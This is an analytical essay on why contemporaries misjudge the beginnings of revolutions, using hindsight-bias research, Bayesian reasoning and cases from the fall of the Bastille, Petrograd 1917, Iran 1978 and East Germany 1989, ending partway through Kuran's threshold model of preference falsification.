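# How contemporaries misread the start of political and technological revolutions

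## What counts as misreading a transformation

A transformation is a lasting change in how a society is governed or in how it produces what it lives on. It is larger than any single event or invention within it. The storming of the Bastille on 14 July 1789, for example, was only one part of the French Revolution. Contemporaries are the people who judge such a change while it is happening, before they know how it will end.

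According to an often repeated but doubtful story, Louis XVI asked on hearing of the attack on the Bastille whether it was a revolt, and the duc de La Rochefoucauld-Liancourt told him it was a revolution. Whether or not this exchange took place, accounts from the time show that within days people saw the attack as a legitimate act of popular revolution, as Risi, Sharma and colleagues note in *Predicting history* (2019).

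The king in the story knew that a crowd had taken a fortress, but he mistook it for a familiar kind of event. Other contemporaries fail to notice a change at all. Both errors are misses, meaning that a transformation was under way and contemporaries did not recognise it. Others recognise a transformation but misjudge its speed or its course, expecting in five years what takes forty, or expecting a reformed monarchy and getting a republic. Still others announce a transformation that never comes, which is a false alarm.

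Each of these four misreadings requires different evidence. Not mentioning a change is weak evidence of not noticing it, because people leave many things they know out of their diaries and treatises. The words people used to describe a change are better evidence that they put it in the wrong category. We can show that someone misjudged the speed of a change only if they gave a date. The same is true of a false alarm, because someone who predicted a change without a deadline can always say it is still coming. For decades after a prediction, it may be impossible to tell a false alarm from a correct forecast with the wrong date.

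### What nobody could have known

Failing to see an event's importance is not always an error. In *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965), the philosopher Arthur Danto gave the example "the Thirty Years War began in 1618". The sentence is true, but nobody could have known it in 1618. Danto used the term "narrative sentences" for sentences like this, which describe one event by referring to later ones.

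To show that even complete information about the present would not solve the problem, Arthur Danto imagined an ideal chronicler who knows everything that has happened so far, including what goes on in other people's minds, but nothing of the future. When Bohemian Protestants threw imperial officials out of a castle window in Prague in 1618, the chronicler could record the act and its motives accurately. The chronicler could not record what later historians care about most, that the act began the Thirty Years' War, because that depended on later events. Likewise, the chronicler could record a birth in the Newton family, but not that a great scientist had been born. Risi and colleagues point out that to recognize the significance of the storming of the Bastille, the chronicler would have had to foresee the whole course of the Revolution and how it changed ideas of sovereignty.

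Philosophers of history have drawn large conclusions from this about how their subject differs from science. *What did Danto show?*, a recent critique, accepts the argument but disputes the conclusions. It separates two obstacles that people tend to confuse. The first is that the matter may not be settled yet. When a population of animals splits, no biologist can say whether a new species has begun, because that depends on what the descendants do. The second is that observers may lack the concept for something that has already happened. Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours looking for fossils in a Welsh valley in 1831, and neither noticed the scored rocks and moraines that a glacier had left all around them. Darwin later wrote that the evidence was as plain as the remains of a burnt-down house.

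Judging contemporaries requires distinguishing between what was not yet settled and what they lacked the concepts to see. People in 1618 did not misread anything by failing to predict a thirty years' war, since the war's length was not yet settled. Darwin did miss something, though forgivably, because he had evidence in front of him that someone with the idea of an ice age would have used. *What did Danto show?* argues that this distinction has negligible practical importance, because everyone already knows that an unsettled question has to wait, and the usual way to get a missing concept is to keep investigating.

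Danto's argument seems right, but it rules out only knowledge of an event's significance, not a good estimate of it. A well-informed diplomat in 1618 could have put the chance of a general war at one in three, and someone with enough such estimates could check how accurate they were. The practical question is whether people can recognise transformations early and reliably enough to be useful. Two numbers measure this. Recall is the share of real transformations that contemporaries flagged, and precision is the share of flagged changes that turned out to be real transformations. Both numbers are needed, because someone who calls every change historic has perfect recall but very low precision. How high each should be depends on how much harm comes from acting on a false alarm. Risi and colleagues observe that people called the moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall historic immediately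 and still do. They used nearly two million American diplomatic cables to test whether such cases are typical.

### Judging the past with the answer in hand

Anyone who asks what people in 1789 ought to have seen already knows what came next. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more foreseeable than it was once one knows it. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave Israeli students a passage of about 150 words on an episode they were unlikely to know, such as the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read the passage alone. Four other groups read it with a final sentence giving a different ending for each group: British victory, Gurkha victory, stalemate with a peace settlement, or stalemate without one. Most of these students were given a false ending. Everyone then estimated, from the passage, how probable each of the four outcomes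 had been.

Students who weren't told how the war between the British and the Gurkhas ended gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. False endings also raised estimates. Students told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those told no ending. Fischhoff ran six such sub-experiments on four episodes, which were this war, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two cases from psychotherapy. In all 24 comparisons, students who were told an outcome gave it a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

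He also expressed the effect in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Learning an ending roughly doubled its odds. A chapter on evaluating intelligence work from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999) misreports this as a doubling of the probability. An outcome with a 33.8% probability rises to about 50% if its odds double, and to about 68% if its probability doubles.

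The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. According to the passage, British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". One set of students rated this fact's relevance on a seven-point scale, giving it 4.28 when they had no ending, 5.78 when they believed that the British had won, and 4.11 when they believed that the Gurkhas had. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, the historian of the surprise at Pearl Harbor, as saying that a signal is always "crystal clear" after the event.

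Two further experiments bear more directly on how we judge people in the past. Fischhoff told 80 students the endings and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing them. Their estimates for the stated outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who hadn't known, almost as large a gap as when students weren't asked to ignore the ending. He then asked 94 others to guess how students who didn't know the ending had answered. Those who knew an ending guessed estimates 8.7 points higher than those who knew none. A reader who wonders how the writer of a memoir of 1788 could have been so blind is doing much the same task.

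People misremember their own forecasts in the same direction. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, the technical report behind their 1975 journal article, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of each of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as his meeting Mao at least once. Later, without warning, they asked the students to recall their estimates. About three quarters tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. The opposite tendency, to remember giving lower probabilities to events they believed had not happened, was weak, at 57%.

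By the students' own later account, a tenth of the events they had originally given no chance of happening took place. In the forecasts as they remembered them, there were almost no such surprises. The sample was imperfect, since only 53% of the forecasters were in class for the second questionnaire and some of the rest answered by post.

One fair objection is that an outcome is itself evidence. If four draws from an urn have given two red balls and two blue, and the fifth is blue, a sensible person will think blue a little more probable than before. Fischhoff accepts this, and also accepts that nobody can state the true probability of an outcome in a single campaign in Nepal. But the objection does not apply to the Nixon study, because there is a record of what students wrote down in February 1972, and misremembering it does not count as learning from the outcome. The objection also does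 not excuse students who were asked to ignore the ending and could not.

Attempts to replicate hindsight bias have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the "answer as if you did not know" experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran a preregistered repeat of the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference; their pooled estimate was 0.12. FORRT's atlas of replications lists another failure, from 2024, but its summary is so similar to that of the Brazilian study that the two may rest on the same data. The larger replication and the Nixon study make it fairly safe to say that the bias exists, but its size is much less certain when people read about unfamiliar history with nothing at stake.

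Warning people about the bias may do little good. In an experiment described in the CIA chapter, people who were told about the bias and asked to compensate for it could not do so. As a remedy, the chapter suggests that anyone reviewing an old judgement ask whether the opposite outcome would have looked predictable from the information available at the time. If a banker refused to finance an invention that later became famous, for example, the reviewer would imagine that the invention had failed and ask whether the refusal would still look foolish.

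### Why famous misses cannot give a rate

If the invention had failed, nobody would quote the banker who dismissed it. People who collect famous misjudgements choose them after the outcome is known, so they gather only dismissals of inventions that succeeded. They leave out dismissals of inventions that failed, as well as predictions of success, whether right or wrong.

| | A transformation followed | None followed |
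|---|---|---|
| Contemporaries announced one | Correct announcement | False alarm |
| Contemporaries did not | Miss | Correct dismissal |

Suppose a collector has 20 quotations, each showing that contemporaries missed a different transformation. They missed 80% of transformations if the period held 25, but 5% if it held 400. The collector can't tell which rate is right from the quotations, and more of them would not help without a count of the transformations that people recognised in time.

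Dismissing novelties would not be a bad habit merely because it meant missing most of the transformative ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 novelties prove transformative, and that contemporaries dismiss 8 of those 10 and 970 of the other 990. They have missed 80% of the transformations, but about 99% of their dismissals (970 of 978) were right. They have also announced 22 transformations, of which only 2 happened. Whether their judgment looks poor or sound depends on which of these results we consider.

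The same selection distorts judgements of living officials. The CIA chapter notes that outsiders who do not regularly read intelligence reports judge the analysts largely by inquiries into known failures. *Hindsight* (Fischhoff, 1974) describes Carl Bowles, a model prisoner in Oregon who absconded from an overnight pass in 1974. A local newspaper declared that his record, "as we read it now", showed that he could not be trusted. The newspaper had no reason to examine the records of prisoners who came back.

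A proper test would need what Risi and colleagues describe as an ideal dataset. It would be a complete census of events, including trivial ones, with each event clearly separate from the next and given one importance score by contemporaries and another by later historians. They concede that this dataset would take decades to build and that events do not come in separate units. Historians still argue, for example, over whether the two world wars were two events or parts of one.

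Individual cases are still useful for studying how a misjudgement came about. They are most useful when someone with the same information judged correctly, because the information was then probably sufficient, although if enough people guess, someone will be right by luck.

### How far an observation should move a belief

A similar comparison applies to a single piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. To update a belief, one multiplies the odds by it:

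new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Someone might argue that a transformation is under way even though the economic statistics are quiet, because statistics are usually quiet early in a transformation. Even if they are, quiet statistics are weak evidence of a transformation, because they are also common without one. If the probability of quiet statistics is 0.9 when a transformation is under way and 0.8 when none is, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125. A person who initially thought a transformation was 50% likely, which is odds of 1 to 1, would move to odds of 1.125 to 1, or about 53% (1.125 / 2.125). A person who began at 10% would move to about 11%.

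Even that three-point rise is too large. On the same probabilities, the chance of a visible jump in output is 0.1 if a transformation is under way and 0.2 if it is not, so a jump would lower the belief from 50% to 33%. Hardly anyone who makes the argument would accept that. If a jump counts in favour of a transformation, quiet statistics must count against it, even if only slightly. With the 0.9 and the 0.8 swapped, quiet statistics lower the belief from 50% to 47%. Earlier transformations also began quietly, which is a reason not to be discouraged by quiet statistics, but it does not make them evidence for a new transformation.

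Continuing to observe quiet doesn't help much either. Nineteen independent observations with a likelihood ratio of 1.125 would raise a belief from 50% to just over 90%, but nineteen quiet quarters in one economy share most of their causes, so they count as far fewer than nineteen independent observations. A single observation of a sign that appears in only 60% of transformations and in 10% of ordinary periods would raise the same belief from 50% to 86%.

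## The fall of the Bastille, July 1789

In early July 1789 both Louis XVI and the National Assembly claimed to govern France. Louis had inherited his throne and, in official doctrine, held it by the grace of God. The Assembly came out of the Estates General, a body of clergy, nobles and commoners that had not met for 175 years until the nearly bankrupt crown called it. On 17 June the commoners' deputies declared themselves the National Assembly and so claimed to speak for the whole nation. The king soon appeared to accept this, but troops were gathering around Paris and Versailles, and on 11 July he dismissed Jacques Necker, a minister on good terms with the Assembly.

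In *Historical events as transformations of structures* (*Theory and Society*, 1996), the historian William Sewell reconstructed what followed Necker's dismissal. The news reached Paris on the afternoon of 12 July. Crowds closed the theatres, broke into gun shops and burned customs posts. On the 13th the electors who had chosen the city's deputies set up a new city government, which raised a militia. On the morning of the 14th a crowd took thirty to forty thousand muskets from the Invalides, a home for old soldiers, but found no ammunition there. They crossed the city to the Bastille, an old fortress and prison where the army kept gunpowder.

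Nearly a hundred attackers died before the garrison let down the drawbridge. Members of the crowd then killed the commander, de Launay, and a city official named Flesselles, and carried their heads on pikes. On the 15th the king asked the Assembly to help restore order. By the end of the 16th he had ordered the troops away and agreed to recall Necker. On the 17th he went to Paris and put the rebels' tricolour rosette on his hat.

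Even people close to these events had trouble finding out what had happened. Thomas Jefferson, the American minister in Paris, wrote on 19 July to John Jay, who handled American foreign affairs. He reported that estimates of the dead among the attackers ranged from 6 to 600, and that most people believed about 30. At Versailles people still thought that 3,000 had died in Paris, and the court had panicked at a false report that 150,000 armed men were coming to massacre the royal family. Jefferson could not find out how the crowd had got into the fortress, because the men who claimed to have been there all told different stories. The newspaper *Les Révolutions de Paris* described venerable old men leaving their cells, one after thirty years, but Sewell notes that the crowd had freed four forgers and three madmen.

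### The king's "nothing" and Liancourt's reply

Louis XVI's journal entry for 14 July 1789 was "Rien", or "nothing". People often quote it as proof that he had no idea what was going on. In *The Origins of Contemporary France*, the nineteenth-century historian Hippolyte Taine compared the journal to a gamekeeper's and argued that days without hunting did not matter to the king.

Louis's journal recorded hunts and engagements. The writer Catherine Delors, quoted in *The Royal Hunt and Bastille Day* (2014), describes it as a log of the animals killed on each royal hunt, with occasional notes on other subjects. An article in History Today calls it an engagement diary and points out that the storming of the Bastille was not an official engagement. When the queen's mother died, Louis recorded that 319 men had paid their respects in the morning and 256 women at six o'clock. The best evidence comes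 from the entries that Taine himself quotes. For 11 July, Louis wrote "nothing; M. Necker leaves." He had started the crisis by dismissing Necker himself, so he can't have meant that nothing important had happened.

The journal therefore doesn't show how much the king knew on 14 July. Jefferson's letter is more useful, though part of it is hearsay. He reported that the Assembly sent two deputations to the king that day and that Louis gave both "dry and hard answers". He had also heard that the royal council had discussed seizing the leading deputies and marching the whole army on Paris. If so, Louis knew the disturbance was serious and still thought he might put it down by force.

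The second anecdote, the duc de La Rochefoucauld-Liancourt's reply to the king, is set on that night. Perl-Rosenthal (2023), in *Ideas of Revolution in the Age of Atlantic Revolutions*, traces the first report of it to Lafayette, who told it in the French parliament on 23 January 1833. In Lafayette's version, the king exclaims that this is a great riot, and Liancourt answers that it is a great revolution. Other versions may date from the 1820s, but even those would have been recorded more than thirty years after the conversation. Scholars have nevertheless long used the story, including the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who used it to pinpoint the birth of the modern idea of revolution.

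Jefferson confirms the visit but mentions no remark about a revolution. In a letter five days afterwards, he reported that Liancourt had forced his way into the king's bedchamber and made him listen to a full account of the day's disasters, and that the king went to bed "deeply impressed". Jefferson had gone to Versailles on 18 July to question eyewitnesses, but this omission is weak evidence against the story, because a private remark might easily not have reached him in four days. His letter also suggests another reason for the king's surrender. The beheading of de Launay frightened the aristocratic party all night, and by morning its most influential members were urging that the king give up everything.

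If Liancourt did use the word "revolution", he probably meant less by it than a modern reader supposes, because on 14 July nobody yet used it to mean a popular uprising that replaces a government by force.

### How the Assembly changed its mind

The attack on the Bastille saved the National Assembly, but the deputies first saw it as a calamity. When the "disastrous news" arrived on the evening of the 14th, all discussion stopped, according to the minutes that Sewell quotes. Educated people, including reformers, thought of crowd violence as a kind of natural disaster that only repression could control. On the 15th the marquis de Sillery warned that the killings had driven the people to a fury that would be very hard to stop. He accused the king's new ministers of provoking the violence to justify using more troops. The deputies feared that the uprising had strengthened the king.

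Their fear was reasonable. The king had the army, and Sewell observes that most breaks with routine come to nothing because the authorities repress them, ignore them or explain them away as exceptions. The outcome depended on whether soldiers would fire on Parisians, and soldiers who meant to refuse had good reason to hide it. The crowd's seizure of muskets from the Invalides had already given one clue. Some 5,000 foreign troops were camped within 400 yards, and Jefferson thought it remarkable that they never moved. Jacques Godechot, the historian on whom Sewell mainly relies for the fighting, considers the bloodless capture of the Invalides the decisive military action because it showed that the king couldn't count on his troops. It was a better guide to what would happen next than the fall of the Bastille later that day, but hardly anyone celebrated it afterwards. The Bastille got the attention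 because it had a sinister reputation and the battle there was bloody.

A delegation from the Assembly visited Paris on the afternoon of the 15th. The deputies expected disorder but found crowds who wept for joy and embraced them. Jean-Joseph Mounier described the visit to the Assembly the next morning. He regretted "the troubles that the capital has suffered" but said that Paris had earned its liberty by its courage. He admitted it was hard not to feel some satisfaction at the destruction of the Bastille, and he looked forward to a statue of a good king on its ruins. That afternoon the deputies learned that Louis would recall Necker and visit Paris.

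Mounier had half-approved of the uprising. The Assembly defended it more fully during a quarrel over violence elsewhere. A crowd in a town near Paris had killed a miller accused of hoarding grain, and twelve deputies had barely saved another man from hanging. When they reported this on 20 July, the conservative Lally-Tolendal moved that the Assembly condemn political violence. Other deputies took this as an attack on the men who had stormed the Bastille. Robespierre asked whether anything could be more legitimate than rising against a conspiracy to destroy the nation. A little-known Breton deputy, de Blesau, warned his colleagues not to confuse riots with "legitimate and necessary revolutions". Buzot credited the armed Parisians with everything the Assembly had gained, and added that citizens might have to take up arms again if despotism returned.

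Then a Paris crowd murdered Foullon, who was associated with Necker's replacement, and his son-in-law Bertier, a royal official whom many blamed for food shortages. Sewell dates the murders to 23 July, although the usual date is the 22nd. In the Assembly's debate on the 23rd, deputies who wanted to condemn these killings first had to explain why those of 14 July were different. Gouy d'Arcy argued that a people breaking its chains could hardly have spared the governor of such a fortress, but that nothing excused the new murders. The Assembly had fallen silent nine days earlier at the news of the Bastille's fall, but now even the conservative Malouet called 14 July "a national insurrection against despotism" and ranked such insurrections above the law.

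Part of the explanation is that the facts had changed. In his postscript, Sewell sets out the deputies' options as a calculation. Supporting the Parisians looked dangerous while violence seemed likely to spread and the king to strike back. It looked much safer once the delegates had found Paris orderly and the king had backed down. This explains why the Assembly took the Parisians' side, but not why deputies adopted a principle that a later crowd could use against them.

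Sewell explains the deputies' change of view through language and emotion. *Le peuple*, "the people", could mean the poor, whom educated men thought violent and irrational, or the whole nation, which the Assembly held to be sovereign. Deputies could therefore stop treating the attackers as the violent poor and start treating them as the nation, while still calling them *le peuple*. Sewell also argues that the ecstatic welcome in Paris made this change thinkable. The speeches support his argument about language well, but his argument about emotion, though plausible, depends heavily on one speech by Mounier.

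Hindsight may also have affected some of the wording of the speeches. Sewell takes them from a reprint of the *Moniteur*, a newspaper that began publication only in November 1789. Its publishers added the July reports later, drawing on other papers. The gloomy reception of the news on the 14th is easier to trust, since someone improving the story afterwards would have had little reason to invent it.

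### What "revolution" meant

According to Sewell, before the Bastille fell, the word "revolution" in politics meant any great change in the affairs of a state. People could have applied it equally to the king's attempt to crush the Assembly and to the uprising that stopped him.

The word "revolution" had long been used loosely. In *Revolution 1.0*, the historian Keith Baker found 4,258 uses of it in a collection of English books from 1640 to 1700, with meanings ranging from the turning of wheels to any important turn in human affairs. One sermon of 1676 praised an "ever-glorious and wonderful Revolution", meaning King Charles II's return to the throne. By the 1750s, Perl-Rosenthal writes, a "revolution of government" could be anything from the fall of a minister to the creation of a new state. Both historians reject Arendt's claim that until the late eighteenth century the word mainly meant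 a return to a starting point, like the circuit of a planet.

In this older sense, Liancourt would have been telling the king that power was about to change hands. That was a good judgement of the day's news, but hardly a prediction of the republic and the Terror.

Sewell argues that the debates of late July first linked popular sovereignty with crowd violence. Political writers had already said that the people were sovereign, and everyone knew that crowds could be violent, but nobody had imagined that a violent crowd could express the people's sovereign will and give the nation a new political system. For Baker, the important change was that people began to see revolution as something they could set out to make, rather than something they recognized in hindsight as having happened to a country. He concludes that there were no "revolutionaries" before 1789.

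Sewell has the whole event last twelve days, from 12 to 23 July, which seems too short for the general meaning of "revolution" to change. Lüsebrink and Reichardt (1988), in *Révolution à la fin du 18e siècle*, studied pamphlets, histories and memoirs and found that writers had already begun to move, after the American Revolution, from "revolutions" in the plural, meaning the ups and downs of governments, to a weightier singular. Perl-Rosenthal finds the old broad sense in regular use into the 1820s. Sewell's claim holds up better as a narrower one about when the French Assembly first declared a popular uprising to be a legitimate source of government. So on the evening of the 14th, the deputies didn't know whether the uprising would succeed, and they had no accepted way to describe it as anything better than a riot.

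### Sewell's definition of an event

Sewell uses the case to define a historical event as a branching sequence of occurrences that contemporaries recognise as notable and that transforms structures in a lasting way. By structures he means the shared ideas, resources and forms of power that keep social life much the same from day to day. In his example, the same first punch in a bar can lead to different outcomes. If the bouncer throws one man out, the matter ends there. If one fighter is white and the other black, the fight may grow into a brawl, bring in the police, set off a citywide riot and sour race relations for years.

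Sewell's definition of a historical event excludes any change that nobody found notable at the time, however deeply it altered the way people lived. So it suits political crises better than slow changes in farming or manufacture, and it can't help measure how often people miss transformations.

Noticing an event also doesn't show that contemporaries understood it. The deputies found the fall of the Bastille notable enough to stop their debate, then misjudged whom it would help. Even Danto's ideal chronicler, who records everything as it happens, could not have recorded that evening whether the fall would produce a lasting transformation. Sewell accepts that historians have to decide afterwards where an event begins and ends, and should do so only tentatively while its consequences are still appearing.

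Sewell's account also makes it harder to judge contemporaries as forecasters, because their judgments could affect the outcome. When deputies declared the uprising a legitimate revolution, they helped to make it one; the approval of the Assembly and the king turned a street battle into the basis of a new government. After killing de Launay, the crowd called for the deaths of the captured garrison, but spared them when the soldiers escorting them asked for mercy. Sewell suggests that if the crowd had killed them all, the Assembly might never have embraced the uprising.

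Deputies could even bring about a transformation by misreading events. In the weeks after 20 July, villagers across much of France armed themselves against imaginary brigands who were said to be cutting down the unripe grain. In a few places peasants attacked the lords' châteaux and burned the records of what they owed. More often, according to research by Clay Ramsay that Sewell finds persuasive, frightened villagers asked the local lord or magistrates to lead them. Georges Lefebvre, who wrote the classic history of this Great Fear, thought it had turned the peasants against the aristocracy.

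Deputies at Versailles took the reports from the countryside for the start of a general rising against the feudal system. They voted on the night of 4 August to abolish that system, partly to calm the unrest, and the reforms also ended tithes, the sale of public offices and the privileges of towns and provinces. If Ramsay is right, most of the villages were calling for their old protectors at the time.

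### Those who saw the scale at once

Some observers recognised the size of the change before the Assembly had decided what to call it. On 16 July, before Louis had gone to Paris to accept his defeat, the British ambassador there, John Sackville, Duke of Dorset, called it "the greatest Revolution that we know anything of" in a dispatch, *British Ambassador's Report*. He also noted how few people had died. On 30 July Charles James Fox, the leader of the opposition in the British Parliament, called it the greatest and best event that had ever happened in the world, in a letter to Richard Fitzpatrick published as *Fox to a friend on the French Revolution*.

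These letters show that some people at the time recognized the importance of what had happened. They don't show that Dorset or Fox was a good judge of importance in general, because people often call recent events the greatest ever. An English diarist quoted by Baker had described the Revolution of 1688 in almost the same words as Dorset's.

Both men also thought the revolution was largely complete. Dorset wrote that it had already "been effected", although he worried about trusting to "the moderation of an offended multitude". Ten days after the Bastille fell, John Brown Cutting, an American in Bordeaux, referred to "the late revolution in the government of France" as if it were over (*John Brown Cutting to John Adams, 24 July 1789*). This was natural given the older meaning of "revolution", by which a revolution had happened once power changed hands.

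### What they expected to happen next

Jefferson left a series of judgements on the Revolution, so his views are unusually easy to check. On 11 July, in his letter *To Thomas Paine*, he described the Assembly as already in undisputed possession of sovereignty. The king dismissed Necker the same day. On the 16th, according to Cutting, Jefferson believed that Louis was now perfectly sincere in his surrender. On the 19th Jefferson told Jay that the whole country would have to pass through the same "paroxysm" as Paris, and would be lucky to come through it as soon and as well. The disorder did spread, as he had predicted, but he was wrong to think it was over in Paris.

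Jefferson was most confident in a letter of 3 August to the diplomat Count Diodati. He wrote that he would agree to be stoned as a false prophet if all did not end well in France, and that this was only the first chapter of the history of European liberty. France became a republic in September 1792 and executed the king in January 1793. The Terror followed, and in 1799 General Bonaparte seized power. By any ordinary reading Jefferson's prediction had failed within a few years, though he had set no date, and an admirer could still argue that France did become a stable democracy in the end.

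His optimism was common that summer. *Semaine mémorable*, a pamphlet dated 24 July, closes with the king's visit to Paris. According to Kuhn's summary in a German commentary, its author believed that nothing now stood in the way of a happy future because the old ministers had lost their influence over the king. There were reasons to expect a reformed monarchy. World History Commons describes Louis as generally and genuinely popular until the summer of 1791, while the Assembly was drafting its constitution, and even the radical journalist Jean-Paul Marat continued to see a need for a strong monarchy. Fox sent his compliments to the Duke of Orleans, whose conduct he thought perfect, but the revolutionaries guillotined Orleans in 1793.

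Other people saw more of the danger. In the debate of 23 July, Gouy d'Arcy warned that the people might get used to bloodshed and that barbarity "could become a habit". Three days earlier, Buzot had thought that citizens might need to rise again, as they did in August 1792, when they overthrew the monarchy. Neither man said when or how this would happen. The most famous warning came from the British politician Edmund Burke, who predicted in his *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) that a popular general would win over the army and become master of the country. But Burke's record was also mixed. In February 1790 he had told the House of Commons that France no longer counted in European politics, yet within ten years its armies had overrun several of its neighbours.

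That belief in French weakness helps to explain the forecast of William Pitt, the British prime minister. In his budget speech of 17 February 1792, he told the Commons that the state of Europe had never given Britain better reason to expect fifteen years of peace. He chose that period because it was about how long he expected the fund for repaying the national debt to take to reach its limit. He also warned that unforeseeable events might upset his calculations, but people who quote the forecast tend to leave out this warning.

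Pitt had said that it was reasonable to expect peace, so a single war could not prove his judgement unsound. Still, he was confident enough to cut taxes and reduce the navy. France declared war on Austria in April 1792 and on Britain the following February, and Britain and France fought, with one short break, until 1815.

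## Russia 1917, Iran 1978 and East Germany 1989: why uprisings surprise

The economist Timur Kuran based a theory of revolution on preference falsification, which means hiding one's real political wishes in public because showing them is dangerous. The same kind of concealment had made the soldiers around Paris so hard to predict in July 1789. If enough people hide their views, nobody can tell how little support a government has, including the people who are hiding them.

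Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used this idea to explain why the revolutions of 1789 in France, February 1917 in Russia and 1978–79 in Iran surprised the world. He extended it to Eastern Europe in *Now Out of Never* (1991). He compares his approach to medical research on why apparently healthy people die of heart attacks. He chose revolutions that had surprised people, so his cases can't show how often revolutions come as a surprise. Some of his evidence is also weak. For example, he cites Frederick the Great's failure to foresee the trouble in France, but Frederick died in 1786, three years before the revolution.

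### Petrograd, 1917

The best-known evidence that the 1917 revolution came as a surprise is a remark by Lenin. He spoke to young workers in Zurich on 22 January 1917, when he was 46. In Kuran's account, which follows the historian Leonard Schapiro, Lenin said that older men like himself would not live to see Russia's great explosion. The tsar abdicated less than eight weeks later.

In a lecture first published after his death, Lenin (1925) said that his generation "may not live to see the decisive battles of this coming revolution", meaning a socialist revolution across Europe. Shortly before, he had called Europe "pregnant with revolution" and predicted that the war would lead to popular uprisings in the coming years. Nothing in the lecture suggests that he expected the tsar to fall in March, but he did not say that it wouldn't happen in his lifetime.

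The lecture also contains a clearer misjudgment, though Lenin is quoting a political enemy. The liberal Pyotr Struve wrote that there was "not yet a revolutionary people in Russia" two days before troops fired on a workers' procession in January 1905. By Lenin's figures, an average of 43,000 Russian workers a year had gone on strike over the previous decade, and 440,000 went on strike in January 1905 alone.

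People in Petrograd in 1917 misjudged events they could see for themselves. Three days before the dynasty fell, the British ambassador cabled London that there had been "some disorders" but "nothing serious". A day later the Tsarina called the general strike a hooligan movement and thought the strikers would probably have stayed at home if the weather had been very cold. But Kuran accepts that the revolution was not a complete surprise. Russia had already had one in 1905, strikes and peasant risings had continued, and neither the tsar's friends nor his enemies thought him fully secure. They believed that the army was loyal and that no revolution could succeed without it, so most of them knew about the danger but misjudged its timing.

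### Tehran, 1978

Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, the Shah of Iran, had oil money, a feared secret police and American support, but protests against him grew through 1978. *Why The United States Was Caught Off Guard On Iran* (Lim) reports that as late as August the CIA judged that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a "prerevolutionary" situation. Major Adamick, writing for the Defense Intelligence Agency during Ramadan that summer, thought the government could probably handle the disturbances. In a top-secret analysis in October, the CIA still expected the Shah to keep his throne for the foreseeable future. *The Unthinkable Revolution in Iran* (Kurzman, 2004) points out that he lost it a hundred days later.

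The CIA's analytical branch then commissioned a study of its own performance, mostly by the political scientist Robert Jervis. Devlin and Jervis (1979), in *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis Mid-1977*, distinguished three meanings of "intelligence failure". The analysts had failed in the first sense, because they had not foreseen what happened, and in the second, because they had overlooked scraps of information from the summer of 1978 that showed the Shah was in serious trouble. It was harder to say whether they had failed in the third, by handling the evidence worse than their readers could fairly expect. Devlin and Jervis thought that probably no one in the branch could have recognised the danger much before September, but that better methods would have improved the odds of doing so before November.

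The analysts were confident partly because they believed that the Shah would use force if things became serious and that the opposition would split. Hardly any event short of the regime's collapse could have shaken either belief. The Shah's restraint was about as likely if he was holding force in reserve as if he would never use it, so it should have barely changed anyone's estimate. Instead the analysts took it as a sign that the situation was not very serious. The two beliefs were also in tension, because a crackdown would probably unite the opposition, and waiting for the opposition to split gave the unrest time to grow.

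Devlin and Jervis found that throughout this period the branch produced no paper mainly about whether the regime could be overthrown. It also knew little about opinion outside the elite. On 27 October, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, asked the CIA's director who the Shah's opponents were and what each group represented, according to the CIA memorandum *Meeting with Dr. Brzezinski, 27 October 1978* (1978).

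Some officials did better. *Intelligence Reporting on the Iranian Revolution* (Byrne, 2019) describes embassy telegrams that recognised the religious opposition and named the exiled Ayatollah Khomeini as its symbolic leader. In October Henry Precht, the State Department's Iran specialist, gave British officials a gloomy forecast of the Shah's chances, but they and his own superiors thought he was badly wrong. American diplomats treated Iran as important once the revolution had begun, but that took much less foresight.

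Around 1960, American analysts had already concluded that the Shah's regime was so unstable that, without major reform, revolution was virtually certain. Their forecast could count as a false alarm or as a correct prediction made some eighteen years early.

### East Germany, 1989

The evidence from Petrograd and Tehran comes mostly from rulers, officials and activists, but for East Germany there is a survey of ordinary people. Four months after the Berlin Wall opened in November 1989, the Allensbach Institute, a West German polling organisation, asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. According to Kuran's 1991 article, 5% said yes, 18% said yes but not so fast, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise.

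Hindsight bias may have led some people to say they had expected the revolution when they hadn't. But the question was about a peaceful revolution, so someone who had expected a bloody one could honestly have said no.

East Germans saw other communist governments give way before their own did. The Nation's *History Didn’t Bring Down the Berlin Wall—Activists Did* describes the marches in Hungary in the spring of 1989 and the opposition party Solidarity's election victory in Poland that summer. Most East Germans could have known about both, but by their own account they did not expect the same at home.

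### How one protester becomes nine

Kuran's explanation starts from thresholds. Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group he would have to see join before he did. An instigator has a threshold of 0%, and someone who would never join has a threshold of 100%.

Kuran's 1989 article derives such thresholds from a choice between two public positions. Let x be a person's private wish, from 0 for the government's programme to 1 for the opposition's. Let S be the share of society that the person expects to back the opposition openly, counting influential people for more. The person compares two payoffs:

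backing the government = f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

backing the opposition = F(S) + N(x)

The functions f and F represent the friendship, favours and safety that each side's supporters get, and each rises as its side grows. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which rises as a person's public position gets closer to their private wish. Neither line includes the benefit of living under a better government, because one person's stand hardly affects who governs.

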